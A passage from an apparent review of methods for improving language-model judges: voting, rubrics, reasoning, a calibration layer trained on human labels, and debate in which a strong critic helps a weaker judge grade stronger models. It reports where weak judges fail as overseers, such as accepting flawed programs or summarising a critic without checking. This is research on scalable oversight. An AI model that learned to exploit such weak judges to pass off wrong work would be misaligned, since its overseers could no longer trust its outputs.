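| Three votes | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Three votes added less than a point here, compared with 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The judge was choosing between two answers, so the extra votes had no tied scores to break. This supports the idea that breaking ties explains much of Lail's gain.

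Reasoning helped most when the judge had to work something out. It raised accuracy from 77% to 96% on mathematics and code, and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons. On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning, with 95% accuracy against 88%. The rubric described a correct refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests, and a judge can't work out that policy by reasoning about the answer.

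Reasoning helps a judge only if the model already has some ability. With reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, improved from 52% to 70% on mathematics and code, but it stayed below 50% on difficult chat and on safety, which is no better than guessing.

### Fitting a weak judge to people's labels

Cao and colleagues improved some judges by refitting their priorities to human labels. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with one request per item. The judge scores an answer on several qualities, such as accuracy, coherence and tone, and a simple classifier, called a calibration layer, predicts the human verdict from those scores. The classifier is trained on human labels, typically 100 to 500, and the language model itself doesn't change.

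On the MT-Bench preference votes, the layer raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 78% to 86%. On summary ratings, it raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.60 to 0.72 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.62 to 0.70 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Kola and colleagues emphasise that the small model with the layer beats GPT-4.1 without it. It does on the summaries, but it was already slightly ahead there without the layer. On MT-Bench, the layer raised the small model's F1 only from 0.63 to 0.67, still far below the 0.78 that GPT-4.1 reached without it. On a set of rated conversations, the layer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 65% to 61%, although F1 rose.

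The layer can also help decide which cases to escalate to people. On MT-Bench, it judged the 44% of cases it was most confident about, with 99.6% accuracy, and left the rest to people. But the test set probably had only about 520 cases, so that accuracy would mean about one error in 230 verdicts, and the true error rate could plausibly be above 2%. The layer may also have been trained on other answers to the same MT-Bench questions.

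Some tasks need more labels than the researchers suggest. With a fifth of the MT-Bench labels, which would be about 400, the layer ranked cases slightly worse than chance, but with a fifth of the summary labels it did almost as well as with the full set. A developer can check whether there are enough labels by holding some back and using them to test whether the layer improves on the judge's own verdicts.

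### A stronger critic for a weaker judge

None of these methods helps a judge find an error that it can't see on its own. A stronger model might help by pointing out the error, so that the weak judge has the easier job of checking one claim. This is the idea behind using debate to let weak judges supervise strong generators.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the answer and the first model's defence of it.

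| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in the judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

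*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, describes a success and a failure. One program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given sum. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, which suggested testing three nodes and a sum of 3 (impossible, because the minimum is 5), the judge checked that case and rejected the program.

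In the other case, a program gave the wrong output when n was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero separately. The program had no code to do this, but the judge accepted the program with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge checked less once it could read a critic. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Because there were only five pairings and the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful judges were also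 the more capable ones, so the results only weakly support using debate with a very small judge.

When the judge saw only the critic's first statement, it reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases, so a long exchange was unnecessary. Debate between equals is a different arrangement and can make verdicts less consistent. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of Qwen3-4B discuss each verdict in different roles, the share of inconsistent verdicts on clearly different answers rose from 13% to 33%.

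Debate may not save money even when it helps, because the strong critic has to read and check every answer, which is most of the work of judging it. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could get nearly the same labels by using the critic's verdict without the weak judge. The weak judge is worth keeping when the developer doesn't trust the strong model to grade a copy of itself.
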